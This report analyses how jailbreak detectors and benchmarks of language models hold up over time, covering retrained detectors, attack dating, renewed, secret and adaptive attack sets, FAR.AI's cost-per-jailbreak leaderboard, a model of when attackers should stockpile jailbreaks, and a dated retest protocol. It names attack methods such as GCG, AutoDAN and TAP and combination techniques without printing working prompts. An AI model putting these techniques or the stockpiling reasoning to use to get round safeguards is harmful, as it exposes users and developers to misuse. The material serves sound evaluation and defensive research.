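Over the nine months, the unchanged detector caught 95.8% of jailbreaks and the one retrained on its own labels caught 99.7%, both with 0.1% false positives. Retraining with a correct label for every prompt did no better. Piet and colleagues attribute this to the slow pace of change. If next week's jailbreaks look much like this week's, the detector labels nearly all of them correctly, and retraining on those labels helps it keep up as jailbreaks change.

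The method needs a well-trained first detector. Piet and colleagues trained one on only a week of human labels and retrained it every two months. With 0.3% false positives, it caught 95.5% of jailbreaks, the same share as a detector they never retrained. With human labels throughout, it caught 99.6%.

The retrained detector also fails on unfamiliar attacks. Piet and colleagues tested it on GCG suffixes and on another automated attack, AutoDAN, neither of which was in the data. It had caught 99.7% of ordinary jailbreaks over nine months, but it caught only 14% of the GCG prompts and 10% of the AutoDAN prompts that drew a harmful answer from a model. Both attacks had been public since 2023, so, as with the network attacks, an attack's date mattered less than whether its family was in the data.

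Their second system did better on these attacks. It takes a prompt that has already drawn a harmful answer, replaces the request with ten others that the model normally refuses, and checks how many different kinds of harm appear in the responses. It caught 79% of the successful GCG prompts and 51% of the AutoDAN ones. But it works only after the model has given a harmful answer, so it is more useful for finding new attacks than for blocking them.

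Later work has not closed this gap. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) tests a method for raising an alarm when jailbreaks from a new source appear in a stream of prompts. The method detected 41% of the new sources, with a confidence interval from 28% to 59%.

### How far the jailbreak results can be trusted

Piet and colleagues followed the first two rules by training on the earliest month and taking harmless prompts and jailbreaks from the same period. The third rule is harder to follow because few people other than the developers know what share of real prompts are jailbreaks. Jailbreaks make up about 17% of the data set. If a detector caught 99.7% of them and flagged 0.1% of harmless prompts, about 99.5% of the prompts it flagged would be jailbreaks. Piet and colleagues also found 54 jailbreaks in the WildChat conversations themselves, or about one in 365. At that rate, only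 about 73% of the prompts flagged by the same detector would be jailbreaks.

The votes are a weak substitute for data on real use. They record what visitors to one website liked, and nobody knows whether attackers divide equally into novices and experts. The 3,000 simulated prompts also contain only 76 templates, so each appears about 40 times on average. Most prompts in any week therefore use a template that probably appeared in earlier weeks, which makes weekly retraining look easier than it would be against a stream of new techniques. Pendlebury and colleagues recommended at least 1,000 apps for each test month. With only about eight new templates a month, a monthly score on new templates alone would be mostly noise.

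The attackers in the data set do not react to the detector. On a real service, people whose prompts stopped working would change them, perhaps within hours, and self-labelling might then fall behind, so 99.7% is probably close to the best this method could do. The data also leave out multi-turn conversations and jailbreaks written for a single request.

The detector may also have learned to recognise the sources. Nearly all the jailbreaks come from prompt-sharing websites, while the harmless prompts come from ordinary conversations, much like the apps from different stores. This could raise every detector's scores, but it would not easily explain why the unchanged one got worse.

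The most important limitation for benchmarks of hosted models is that Piet and colleagues assumed a fixed language model. In 2023, OpenAI was replacing the models behind ChatGPT every few months. A template that stopped working would lose votes, and users would write new ones to get around the new safeguards. Piet and colleagues suggest that successful jailbreaks changed because companies trained their models against existing jailbreaks. If so, the attacks changed partly because of patching, and the data set records how the attacks changed but not how the models did.

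Few studies use real dates so far. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) reports that its monitor detected the arrival of real jailbreaks in 17 of 20 trials. But the researchers chose when to insert the jailbreaks, and they say this does not test a shift that occurs naturally over time.

### The four dates a hosted model needs

A researcher who trains a detector knows what is in the training data and can easily check the time order. For a hosted model, the equivalent of the training data is everything that the developer had seen when it last changed any part of the target. Four dates determine whether an attack was new to the target:

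| Date | What it settles | Can outsiders know it? |
|---|---|---|
| Training cutoff | The latest attacks that the model's weights could have learned from | Partly, since many published cutoffs cover only the first stage of training |
| Last safeguard update | The latest attacks that a classifier, system prompt or routing rule could target | Rarely |
| Disclosure date | When the developer was told of the attack or it became public | Only if nobody reported it privately first |
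| Test date | Which updates were already in place | Yes |

An attack counts as unseen only if it was disclosed after both the model's training cutoff and the last safeguard update before the test. Suppose a model has a training cutoff in January, a researcher publishes an attack on 1 June, and the developer retrains a classifier on 10 June. The attack is unseen in a test on 5 June but may not be in a test on 20 June, even though the model's name and training cutoff are the same.

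Researchers often compare only the disclosure date with the training cutoff. *PentestEval* (2025), for example, sorts software vulnerabilities by whether they became public before or after each model's cutoff. This is reasonable for a test of general knowledge but weak for jailbreaks, partly because developers teach a model how to respond, including what to refuse, in post-training. The published cutoff usually describes pre-training, the earlier stage in which the model learns from a huge collection of text, as *Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent* (2026) points out. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview has a cutoff of January 2025 but came out in February 2026, so Google had 13 months in which it could have added newer material in post-training.

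Some developers give both dates. According to *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra has pre-training data up to September 2025 and post-training data up to May 2026. For Claude Haiku 4.5, *Vibenix* (2026) lists a knowledge cutoff of February 2025 and a post-training cutoff of July 2025. For OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, *Vibenix* found only a knowledge cutoff of May 2024, more than 14 months before the model's release. *Beyond Passing Tests* found no stated cutoff for models from DeepSeek, Qwen, Z.ai and Moonshot.

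Relying on a model's training cutoff instead of its snapshot date can lead to a false conclusion. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) states that GPT-4o could not have trained on three benchmarks because all three appeared after its cutoff of October 2023. But the snapshot it tested is dated August 2024, and by the study's own dates two of the benchmarks were public by June 2024, so OpenAI could have used them in post-training. The argument is sound only for the third, which appeared in October 2024.

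The release date is a safer limit for the weights, and for a downloaded model a tester needs no other. A hosted snapshot also depends on safety classifiers and routing, which can change after release, and developers seldom publish the dates of those updates. Fable 5 is an exception, since Anthropic announced that the model returned on 1 July 2026 with a new classifier. For most hosted models, an outsider who tests an attack after its disclosure cannot show that it was still unseen.

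### Why publication dates come too late

Testers usually date an attack by the paper or post that describes it, but the developer may already have known about it for months. Researchers often warn companies before they publish, as Zou and colleagues did with GCG. Researchers may also have built the attack by trying thousands of prompts on the hosted model, which all passed through the developer's servers. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a safety filter in commercial use that looks for new kinds of jailbreak in the traffic it screens, generates similar examples and retrains itself on them. A filter like this could start blocking an attack before its inventors finish writing the paper.

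Even the disclosure date can be too late, because nobody has to tell a developer what is in its own logs.

The dates in public collections may be later still. Piet and colleagues dated each JailbreakChat template by the day it got the most votes, ignoring earlier appearances. This suited their experiment because they wanted to know when an attack became popular, but OpenAI could have read the template on the day someone first posted it.

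Malware researchers have the same trouble with dates collected by third parties. Chow and colleagues compared the dates when apps appeared on Google Play with the dates when they first reached VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus engines. For malicious apps from 2023, the VirusTotal dates matched the Google Play dates no better than random later dates did. Old malware also reappears years later, so a recent sighting does not mean it is new.

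With jailbreaks, late dates make a target look more robust to new attacks than it is. Suppose a tester counts 100 attacks as unseen because they were all published after the last known update, but the developer had already found 40 of them in its logs and blocked them. If the other 60 succeed half the time, the tester measures an ASR of 30% on unseen attacks, when the true figure is 50%.

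## Fixed, renewed, secret and adaptive attack sets

Outsiders can seldom show that a developer has not seen an attack, so testers need attacks that remain informative even if the developer has seen them. A fixed attack set uses the same prompts for every target and date. Testers can renew a set by rerunning the procedure that produced it to get new prompts. They can also keep a set secret, or let the attacker adapt the prompts to each target.

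| Attack set | What it still measures after the developer reacts | Comparability | Cost | Risk of leaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, public | Resistance to those exact prompts | High | Low | Already public |
| Renewed | Resistance to new prompts, mostly from known attack families | Good for rankings, weaker for scores | Moderate | Each new set leaks once published or sent to a hosted model |
| Secret | Resistance to unseen prompts, until they leak | High within one edition, but outsiders cannot check it | High | Grows with every hosted model tested and every reviewer |
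| Adaptive | What a particular attacker can do with a particular budget | Low unless skill and budget match | Usually highest | The developer receives every attempt |

Fixed attack sets work well on downloaded models, which developers cannot patch, but some testers no longer trust such sets on hosted models. When FAR.AI built its *AI Security Leaderboard*, it took techniques from public sources but wrote its own prompts, because it expected developers to have patched "widely-circulated exact attacks".

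### Renewing the prompts

Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreak Distillation*, describe a way to produce a new set of attack prompts with little human work:

1. They take 200 harmful requests from HarmBench and four small downloadable models, which they call development models.
2. They run existing attack methods, such as TAP and PAP, against the development models. This produces a large pool of attack prompts.
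3. They count how many of the development models each prompt breaks.
4. They keep the 500 most successful prompts and send the same 500 to every model they want to test.
5. To renew the set, they repeat the process with different random choices, or add newer models and attacks.

The selection step greatly increases the ASR. On ten models that had played no part in building the set, 500 random prompts from the pool succeeded 53.1% of the time and the 500 best succeeded 81.8% of the time. But very effective prompts make models harder to distinguish, because the ASR is then close to the maximum for most of them. When Zhang and colleagues instead picked the best prompts for each request in turn, the average ASR fell to 73.3%, but the share of model pairs they could separate with confidence rose from 71% to 84%.

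When researchers choose prompts by their success on other models, the target has no influence on which prompts they keep. This also avoids the selection effect described earlier, which lowers scores on a retest.

Zhang and colleagues built a second attack set that shared no prompts with the first, to check whether a renewed set gives similar results. The ten models ranked similarly on both sets, with 4 of the 45 possible pairs of models changing order (a Kendall rank correlation of 0.82, where 1 would mean identical rankings).

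This is good evidence that rankings from two editions are comparable, but the scores may not be. If a model scores 70% on one edition and 60% on the next, the second set may simply be weaker. Running both sets on one downloaded model would show whether it is. The experiment used the same models for both sets, and no developer could react to the first set before the second, so it does not show how well a renewed set would expose a patch.

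In principle, new prompts should get past a filter that recognises only the old ones. They will work less well against a developer that uses Rapid Response. A low attack success rate would then partly reflect a real improvement, since the developer would have blocked much of the attack family. To find other weaknesses, the tester needs new attack methods as well as new prompts.

### Turning new papers into attacks

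Adding a new attack to a benchmark is slow because somebody has to turn the paper describing it into working code. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, ICML 2026) automates this work with AI agents. One agent reads the paper and plans the program, another writes it, and a third checks the code against the plan and requests corrections. The system then runs the attack under the paper's conditions. If the attack success rate is more than 10 percentage points below the published one, a further agent looks for the cause and revises the code. The system took 28 minutes on average to produce an attack.

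Fang and colleagues reproduced 30 attacks this way, and the ASRs averaged only 0.26 points above the published ones. That average makes the system look more accurate than it is, because high and low results cancel out. The average absolute gap was 5.7 points, and individual results ranged from 16 points too low to 20 points too high. The system also depends on the original researchers' code. When Fang and colleagues built five attacks both with the code and from the paper alone, the average ASR was 86% with the code and 67% without it.

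On a hosted model, the comparison with the published ASR also cannot distinguish a programming mistake from a patch. If the developer had blocked an attack since the paper appeared, a perfect copy would score too low, and the system would try to "repair" it by changing it. Six attacks went through this repair step, and five came closer to their published scores. The sixth remained 16 points short on GPT-4.1. Fang and colleagues suspect differences in settings such as message formatting, but a patch could have had the same effect.

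They then ran all 30 attacks on ten models with one judge. The results for a single model varied enormously:

| Model | Average ASR | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 78.8% | 50% | 100% |
| GPT-5.1 | 29.5% | 0% | 94% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (downloadable) | 9.1% | 0% | 82% |

With differences this large, adding or dropping a few attacks can change a benchmark's average a lot. A model could appear to become more or less safe from one month to the next even if neither the model nor its safeguards had changed. Fang and colleagues plan to publish numbered versions of the attack collection and rerun old tests on each, which would help, but they have not yet done so.

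In the GPT-5.1 results, an attack's age explains at most part of how well it worked. Two attacks from 2023 scored 0% and the most successful one dates from October 2025, as one would expect if OpenAI had blocked the older attacks. But an attack from October 2024 still scored 78%, and one from June 2025 scored 0%.

Fang and colleagues acknowledge that their system could help people misuse published attacks. It could also help developers turn a new paper into training data for a classifier on the day it appears, so patches would become more up to date along with benchmarks.

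### Keeping the attacks secret

The consortium MLCommons did not publish the attack prompts or code for its *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, or say which attacks it used. It tested eight downloadable models on 264 harmful requests, first as written and then with jailbreaks. The share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65%.

Jailbreaks raised the share of unsafe responses by less than in version 0.5, but MLCommons warns against treating this as progress. The results by model size support this warning. For the three models with at most 31 billion parameters, the rise was about 21 points, close to the 19.8 points in version 0.5. The lower overall figure comes from the five larger models.

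Even the two percentages are uncertain. On a human-labelled sample, the automated judge wrongly marked 37.9% of the safe responses as unsafe. If it had done so throughout the benchmark, it would have reported at least 37.9% unsafe responses even for a perfectly safe model. The reported figure was half that, so the labelled sample must have been harder to judge than the benchmark as a whole, and its error rates cannot be used to correct the headline figures.

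Secrecy also offers limited protection, because a developer could have trained a model against both the requests and the attacks without seeing any of the finished prompts. The 264 requests come from a public collection of about 12,000, although MLCommons plans to switch to private ones. The attacks come from research papers, practitioners' reports and community submissions. Like a renewed set, a secret set can reveal that a developer has blocked only exact prompts, but blocking the whole attack family will still lower the score.

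It is also hard to keep a set secret while using it to test hosted models. MLCommons left these models out, partly to control who stores its prompts and partly because terms of service may forbid such tests. This protected the prompts but excluded many of the most widely used models.

When a tester sends secret prompts to a hosted model, the developer's monitoring may flag them, and the developer may train its next classifier on them even if nobody there knows about the benchmark. The developer could agree not to store the prompts, but the tester could not easily verify that. After a test of models from three companies, each company may have the whole set. The first result for each model is then the most informative, since a better score a year later may come from training on the prompts used in the first test. Using a different part of the set each time would slow this down, but the results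 would be less precise because each test would use fewer prompts.

People can leak prompts too. One of MLCommons' member organisations has reviewed the attack code, and the benchmark's contributors include employees of Google DeepMind and Microsoft, which build models. There is no sign that anyone has leaked the prompts. Other researchers can check the attacks only if MLCommons gives them access, and each person with access adds to the risk of a leak.

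### The cost of finding a jailbreak

Testers can measure how much effort it takes to find a prompt that works reliably, instead of how often a set of prompts works. FAR.AI did this in July 2026, using 67 mostly public techniques that can be combined in more than 100 million ways. Some techniques place the harmful request inside other content, such as a fictional document. Others disguise the text or use claims of authority or follow-up questions.

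FAR.AI tested 1,000 random combinations and another 500 chosen by an experienced attacker. The 360 harmful requests covered five threat areas (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber), with 72 requests in each. To save money, FAR.AI first tried each combination on eight requests per area and dropped those that succeeded on fewer than half. The remaining combinations had to pass a similar test on 24 requests, and then succeed on at least 75% of all 72. A combination that did so in at least one area counted as a universal jailbreak.

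| Model | Found among 1,000 random combinations | Found among 500 expert combinations | Cost per jailbreak, random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

FAR.AI's launch statement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), describes this as a more than hundredfold spread in cost, but the two ends of the range are different kinds of figures. The $58 is what FAR.AI spent on the random search divided by the number of jailbreaks it found. The $14,000 is a statistical lower bound. If n random attempts all fail, the success rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, so the lower bound on cost rises with the number of attempts. If FAR.AI had tried ten times as many combinations and still found nothing, it would have reported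 a bound about ten times as high for the same model.

FAR.AI also estimated the cost for an attacker who stops after finding one jailbreak and confirming that it is reliable. By that measure, jailbreaking Grok 4.5 cost $102 to $206 in four of the five areas, while the bound for the strongest models was again about $14,000, roughly 70 to 140 times as much. In the fifth area, biology, the random search found no universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro either. The gap between the models is clearly large, but its exact size depends on the method.

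All these figures are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software. They are more useful for comparing models than for estimating what a real attack would cost.

### Why passing proves less than failing

One reliable jailbreak shows that a model is vulnerable, but failing to find one doesn't show that none exist. If 1,000 randomly chosen combinations all fail, up to 0.3% of all combinations might still work, which could mean 300,000 jailbreaks among 100 million combinations.

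FAR.AI's automated judge also missed 23.6% of the real successes in a sample labelled by people. At that rate, a combination that truly worked on 90% of requests would score about 69%, below the 75% threshold. The judge probably misses fewer of the clearest successes, since it still counted 385 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, but some effective combinations may have fallen just short of the threshold.

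FAR.AI also held some attacks back and left out adaptive ones. In its launch statement, FAR.AI called the leaderboard "a floor, not a clean bill of health". FAR.AI's Gleave discussed the results on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. According to the notes for that episode, *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, a determined expert needs weeks to break OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. So even the two models that passed can probably be broken, though with much more effort.

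The July results are from the leaderboard's first round, and FAR.AI plans to add new models and revise the attacks. Before publication, it gave developers a full version of the report so they could improve their safeguards. If it reused the same 1,500 combinations, Grok or Gemini could therefore score better because their developers had patched those combinations. FAR.AI could avoid much of this problem by drawing new combinations from the same 100 million, though developers may also have trained against the underlying techniques.

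Ten of the expert combinations were universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3, and none were on Grok 4.5. The number of universal jailbreaks in the other areas stayed about the same or rose. FAR.AI used the same combinations in every area, so a patch against the techniques themselves should have lowered the numbers in the other areas too. The drop in biology is more likely due to better protection for that area in particular.

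### Hours of expert work

The UK government's AI Security Institute measures how long its experts take to break a model. Davies (2025) reported in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk from the institute, that this time had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months for some models. The experts still broke every system they tested.

Patching distorts this measure less than it distorts an ASR on fixed prompts. An expert who finds that a known attack no longer works will try something else, and the measure includes the extra time this takes. If the extra time is only a few minutes, the patch did little to stop a skilled attacker.

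However, the time depends heavily on the request and the company. Jailbreaks for biological misuse took about 5 hours, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content, so reporting a single time for a model can hide its weakest area. Davies also said the latest models from some companies took about 30 minutes and those from others about 5 hours.

The time needed to break a model also depends on the experts. Someone who has already broken one version knows where to start on the next, so the 42-fold rise may understate how much harder the task has become for a newcomer. A lucky idea can also cut a week's work to an afternoon. Repeating the test with several experts would show how much the times vary, but few organisations can afford many days of expert work on every model.

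### Attackers who adjust

Tests from 2025 and 2026 suggest that defences effective against fixed prompts often do much worse against attackers who adapt. In Franco's tests, described earlier, public disguises and templates almost never worked on Claude Opus 4.8 or Claude Fable 5, but the adaptive attack TAP succeeded about 9% of the time on Opus 4.8 and about 5% on Fable 5.

*Proprietary problems*, from Cisco, which sells security products, compares single prompts with iterative multi-turn attacks on 15 models. Claude Opus 4.5's ASR rose from 2.19% to 11.16%, and GPT-5.4's from 2.74% to 24.68%. The ASRs of Gemini 3 Pro and one version of Grok 4.1 Fast rose by more than 54 percentage points. GPT-5.4's ASR under iterative attack was more than twice Opus 4.5's, but someone who relied on the single-prompt results would have thought the two models almost equally robust.

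Adjustment probably explains only part of these increases, because iterative attacks also give the attacker more tries. Three of Amazon's Nova models instead had lower ASRs under the iterative attacks.

An adaptive method can also become outdated. TAP adjusts to every target, yet it was among the attacks that scored 0% on GPT-5.1 in Fang and colleagues' tests. On that model, methods that learn from the target's replies averaged 27%, compared with 51% for methods that try many prompts and keep the best. On GPT-4, the methods that learn from replies had the higher average. Programs such as TAP rewrite prompts in recognisable ways, and a developer can train a model to resist them. Running an old adaptive program therefore does not replace testing against a person who can invent a new approach.

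Defenders of fixed sets can fairly reply that adaptive results depend on the attacker's skill and budget, as Zhang and colleagues argue. Researchers often give adaptive attacks more computing power on some models than on others, and small changes in the set-up can greatly change the ASR. If one team breaks a model and another does not, the second team may have been less skilled or stopped sooner.

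FAR.AI's results show how much skill can matter even without adaptive attacks. Both of its searches used the same 67 techniques, but 6% of the combinations in the random search were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, compared with 77% of those chosen by one expert, about a 12-fold increase. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the share rose from 2% to 46%, about a 26-fold increase.

However, the two searches largely agreed about which models and areas were weakest. Across the ten model-area pairs for Grok and Gemini, the rank correlation between the two sets of ASRs was 0.93. This suggests that attackers with different skills may rank targets similarly even if their success rates are far apart. This evidence is limited because both searches drew on the same techniques, and an adaptive attacker could find quite different weaknesses.

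The objection is therefore a good reason to report the attacker's experience, number of attempts and hours spent. It does little to justify relying on fixed prompts alone, because those also represent an attacker of a particular skill level, someone who copies an attack and gives up if it fails.

### Jailbreaks that attackers keep for later

All these methods can miss attacks that someone has found but is deliberately not using. *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)*, an essay on the blog dlscience, offers a simple model of when an attacker would hold a jailbreak back. Using it makes the developer more likely to find and patch it. Waiting is also risky, because someone else may report the jailbreak or it may not work on the next model. But if it still works, the attacker can use it on a more capable model.

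Let d be the delay in months and h the half-life of the jailbreak, meaning the time after which it has a 50% chance of still working. The chance that it works after d months is then 2^(−d/h). Let t be the time in which the models' capabilities double. The essay's author assumes that each doubling adds the same amount of value, so a working jailbreak is worth 1 + d/t times as much after d months as it is today. The expected value of waiting is the product of the two:

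U(d) = 2^(−d/h) × (1 + d/t).

Setting the derivative to zero gives 1/t = (ln 2/h) × (1 + d/t). Solving for d, and ruling out negative delays, gives the best delay:

d* = max(0, h/ln 2 − t).

The author uses a doubling time of 4.3 months, based on the evaluation group METR's estimates of how long a task AI can complete. The half-lives in this table are only examples:

| Half-life | Best delay | Chance that the jailbreak still works | Expected value, compared with using it now |
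|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | None | 100% | 1.0 times |
| 6 months | 4 months | 60% | 1.2 times |
| 12 months | 13 months | 47% | 1.9 times |
| 24 months | 30 months | 42% | 3.4 times |

If a jailbreak's half-life is 12 months, the attacker should wait about 13 months, even though the jailbreak is more likely than not to have failed by then. If it still works, it will be worth about four times as much, which outweighs the risk of losing it.

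If many attackers reason like this, public benchmarks and developers' logs will contain too few of the strongest attacks, and safeguards will look better than they are. Fixed sets, renewed sets and MLCommons' secret set mostly reuse methods that somebody has already revealed. A skilled adaptive attacker might rediscover a hidden jailbreak, but the tester could not know how many others remained.

The model leaves out several reasons to act sooner. A criminal may need money now, and a bug bounty may pay more today than a risky attack would next year. An attacker may also be able to use a jailbreak many times before anyone notices, which removes much of the need to choose between now and later. The result also depends on the assumption that value grows by equal steps. If value instead doubled along with capability, an attacker whose jailbreak had a half-life longer than 4.3 months would always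 gain by waiting longer. The author acknowledges that value could grow faster than the model assumes, or level off.

Gleave thinks it reasonably likely that some well-funded groups are stockpiling jailbreaks, although the essay offers no direct evidence that anyone is. Gleave also sees jailbreaks becoming assets similar to zero-days, which are software flaws still unknown to their maker, and cites an estimate that zero-days survive for a median of about five years. With a half-life that long, the delay recommended under the formula would be nearly seven years, whereas with a half-life of less than three months it would be zero.

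Nobody has measured the half-life of jailbreaks, so the model shows that waiting can be rational but not how long attackers actually wait. Measuring it would require repeatedly testing undisclosed jailbreaks on hosted models, and each test could reveal the jailbreak to the developer and shorten the life being measured.

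## A dated test protocol, step by step

A tester can measure how patching affects a model's scores by trying each attack before the developer hears of it, repeating the test on known dates afterwards, and continuing to add new attacks. This proposed protocol combines practices from antivirus testing, software security and earlier jailbreak studies. Researchers have tried most of the steps on language models, but none of the studies discussed so far combined them all.

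| Step | Origin | Tried on language models? |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the judge, attempts and budget | Jailbreak benchmarks, preregistration | Yes |
| Record the version name and time of every call | Antivirus testing | Yes |
| Run a frozen open-weight model as a reference | Control computers in antivirus tests | Partly, as a yardstick for grades |
| Test all targets in one short window before disclosure | Antivirus testing | Partly, over about two weeks |
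| Hold back unpublished variants | Held-out test data in machine learning | On researchers' own defences, but not on a developer's patch |
| Disclose the attacks | Software security | Yes |
| Retest at set intervals with variants, controls and harmless prompts | Antivirus testing, studies of changing APIs | Only with attacks that were already public |
| Build a new attack cohort each period at equal budget | Antivirus testing | Partly, on successive versions of a model |

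### Preparing the test

The tester starts by writing down what counts as a success, which judge decides, how many attempts each request gets and how much each attack may cost. Nguyen and colleagues recommend giving all attacks the same number of responses, but they point out that the attacks can still use different amounts of compute. One attack may call a second language model to write its prompts, while another only fills in a template. The plan should therefore limit money and working hours as well as attempts.

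More attempts also give the judge more chances to err. If a judge wrongly accepts 2% of failed responses and its errors are independent, 25 failed attempts at one request have a 40% chance of producing at least one false success. The tester should therefore check the judge on the whole procedure as well as on single responses. The tester should also make as many attempts with the plain requests as with the attacks. When Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 unaltered requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 100 times each, their language-model judge counted half of the requests as broken.

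Writing the plan before the first call is a form of preregistration, which stops the tester from later choosing the judge or retest date that gives the most striking result. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science treats preregistration as best practice in its guide for outside evaluators, *Best Practice* (2026). The network, a group of nine countries and the European Union, also advises using the same scoring for every model and date, but lets prompts differ when the aim is to measure what a model can do. For jailbreaks, this would mean reusing the same prompts when retesting one cohort but letting attackers write new ones for the next.

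The tester also has to prepare the unpublished variants in advance. Sending a variant to a hosted model reveals it, so the tester cannot score it before disclosure and still treat it as unseen afterwards. The tester can instead split the variants at random and use a different batch for each test. For example, if a cohort has 20 attack families with 100 prompts each, the tester can divide the 2,000 prompts into five random batches of 400, each with 20 prompts from every family. The tester runs the first batch on the target before disclosure, then sends it to the developer. The other four stay private until they are used, one per retest. Because the split was random, the first batch's score is a fair estimate of what the others would have scored on the same day. This comparison is noisier than sending the same variants twice, but the developer will not have seen the wording of the prompts used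 in each retest.

The split works only if nobody has picked the prompts in one batch for their success on the target. The tester should also develop the attacks on harmful requests that are not in the final test. For *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, the testers chose each attack's settings using about 15 requests that they left out of the results.

The reference is an open-weight model that the tester downloads and never changes. In 2009, AMTSO's example of a good antivirus test included a similar control system, which matches the other test computers and shows how the threats behave. MLCommons grades each system by dividing its share of unsafe responses by that of one fixed reference system. Testers should run the reference on their own computers, because a hosting company can withdraw even an open-weight model. MLCommons lost two of the ten models it had selected when the host, Together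 AI, changed its offering.

If the same prompts later get a clearly different score on the reference model, something has gone wrong in the judge or the test script. The reference model can also show whether one cohort of attacks is stronger than another, as long as nobody used it to build the attacks. MLCommons tried to exclude models that had helped create its attacks, but discovered after the test that one of them was among the eight it had tested.

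### The first test and disclosure

For every call, the tester records the model name, time, account, settings, full response and any error or block notice. The time matters because a developer can release many models under the same name. Abraham and Bucknall found that DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases over nineteen months. The International Network also advises evaluators to keep the judge's logs and to note whether the model's safeguards were on. Sending a few change-detection prompts at the start and end of the test may reveal an update made during it.

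The tester then sends the first batch to all targets within a few days, in random order, so that no developer has much more time to react than another. *AI Security Leaderboard* shows how hard this is when companies keep releasing models. FAR.AI tested Gemini 3.1 Pro in the week of 29 June 2026 and the other three models in its main ranking in the week of 13 July. In the first week it also tested older models from Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI with the same toolkit. These companies' servers had therefore processed similar attacks about two weeks before FAR.AI tested their newest models, long enough to retrain a classifier.

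Patching probably did not affect the ranking. The older models from Anthropic and OpenAI had already resisted every attack in the first week, and FAR.AI found more universal jailbreaks for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 in its random search than it had for Grok 4.3. The published dates are still useful because they show, for example, that Claude Fable 5 already had the classifier that Anthropic added before the model's return on 1 July.

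After the first test, the tester sends all affected developers, on the same day, a full description of each technique and the first batch. The tester records the dates of the first call, the report to developers and any publication, because a developer may start working on a patch after any of them.

### Retests and new cohorts

The first retests have to come early, because some developers can patch an attack within days. A reasonable schedule would be 7, 30, 90 and 180 days after disclosure. On each date the tester sends:

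- the first batch again, which the developer has seen
- one unused batch of variants
- a control attack that uses an unrelated technique
- harmless prompts, both ordinary ones and near-misses that resemble the attacks

The tester also runs the attack prompts on the frozen reference. The idea of including harmless prompts also comes from antivirus testing, since AMTSO's example includes harmless files to catch false alarms. The control attack needs unused prompts each time for the same reason the variants do.

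At regular intervals, for example every three months, attackers build a new cohort of attacks with the same budget as before. Tools such as the one by Fang and colleagues make it easy to turn published papers into working attacks, but those attacks belong in the cohort of the period in which they first appeared. They cannot provide a score from before disclosure, which requires someone to find attacks that the developers have not heard about.

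### Reading the table of cohorts

The following results are invented, and describe one hosted model whose name did not change. The harmful requests and the judge also stayed the same. The tester tried each prompt ten times and disclosed each cohort right after its first test.

| Attack cohort | January test | April test | July test |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 40% | 12% | 5% |
| April | | 38% | 9% |
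| July | | | 37% |

New attacks succeeded 40% of the time in January, 38% in April and 37% in July, so someone prepared to develop a new attack would have found the model almost as easy to break in July as in January. A benchmark with a fixed attack set would show only the first row, where ASR fell from 40% to 5%, and a reader might think that the model had become eight times harder to attack.

Each row follows one cohort as it ages, so a defender can use it to see how long a published attack stays dangerous. A row cannot show why the score fell, because a patch, a better model or a fault in the test could each produce the same results. The variants, controls and frozen reference help to distinguish these causes.

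Each column compares attacks of different ages tested on the same date. In July, an attacker could copy a January attack and succeed 5% of the time, or develop a new one and succeed 37% of the time. The July attacks did better because they were new. The January attacks succeeded 40% of the time when they were first tested.

The diagonal (40%, 38%, 37%) shows how often attacks succeed before the developer has heard about them, and it comes closest to measuring general robustness. The next diagonal (12%, 9%) shows each cohort's success rate three months later. The January cohort kept 30% of its original success rate and the April cohort 24%, so the developer may have become slightly better at blocking disclosed attacks.

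The diagonal is meaningful only if the attackers put in the same effort each time. Suppose each attempt in January had an independent 5% chance of success. At least one of ten attempts would then succeed 40% of the time. If the developer more than halved the chance per attempt by July, to 2.3%, that figure would fall to 21%. But if the July attackers made 20 attempts, it would be 37%, and readers of the table would miss a large improvement.

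More skilled attackers or a better language model for writing the attacks would have the same effect. Using one downloaded model to write attacks throughout makes results from different dates easier to compare, but that model gradually falls behind what real attackers have. Using a current model at each date gives a more realistic score, but part of any rise may come from the attacker's progress. A tester with enough money should run both and report a diagonal for each.

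The frozen reference offers a partial check on attack strength. If the January and April cohorts both scored 50% on it and the July cohort scored 65%, the July attacks were probably stronger, and the flat diagonal would hide some improvement in the hosted model. This check is weak for attacks tuned to the hosted model, because even strong ones often fail on other models.

A tester can also fix the result and measure the effort needed to reach it. Davies did this when reporting how many hours experts needed to break a model. If the July attackers needed twice as long as the January attackers to reach a 40% success rate, the model had become harder to attack. This method avoids the problem of unequal budgets but still requires attackers of similar skill.

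### Figures to report

Five figures summarise a cohort's results. In the invented January cohort, the early retests gave 33% on day 7 and 18% on day 30.

| Figure | How to calculate it | January cohort (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Success before disclosure | ASR of the first batch in the first test | 40% |
| Success after a stated number of days | ASR of the same prompts on that day | 12% after 90 days |
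| Time until success halves | The retests between which the ASR fell to half or less | Between 7 and 30 days |
| Share of variants also blocked | 1 − (ASR of an unused batch ÷ ASR of the first batch before disclosure) | 1 − 28/40 = 30% after 90 days |
| Change in false refusals | Share of harmless prompts refused after disclosure, minus the share before | From 4% to 7%, up 3 points |

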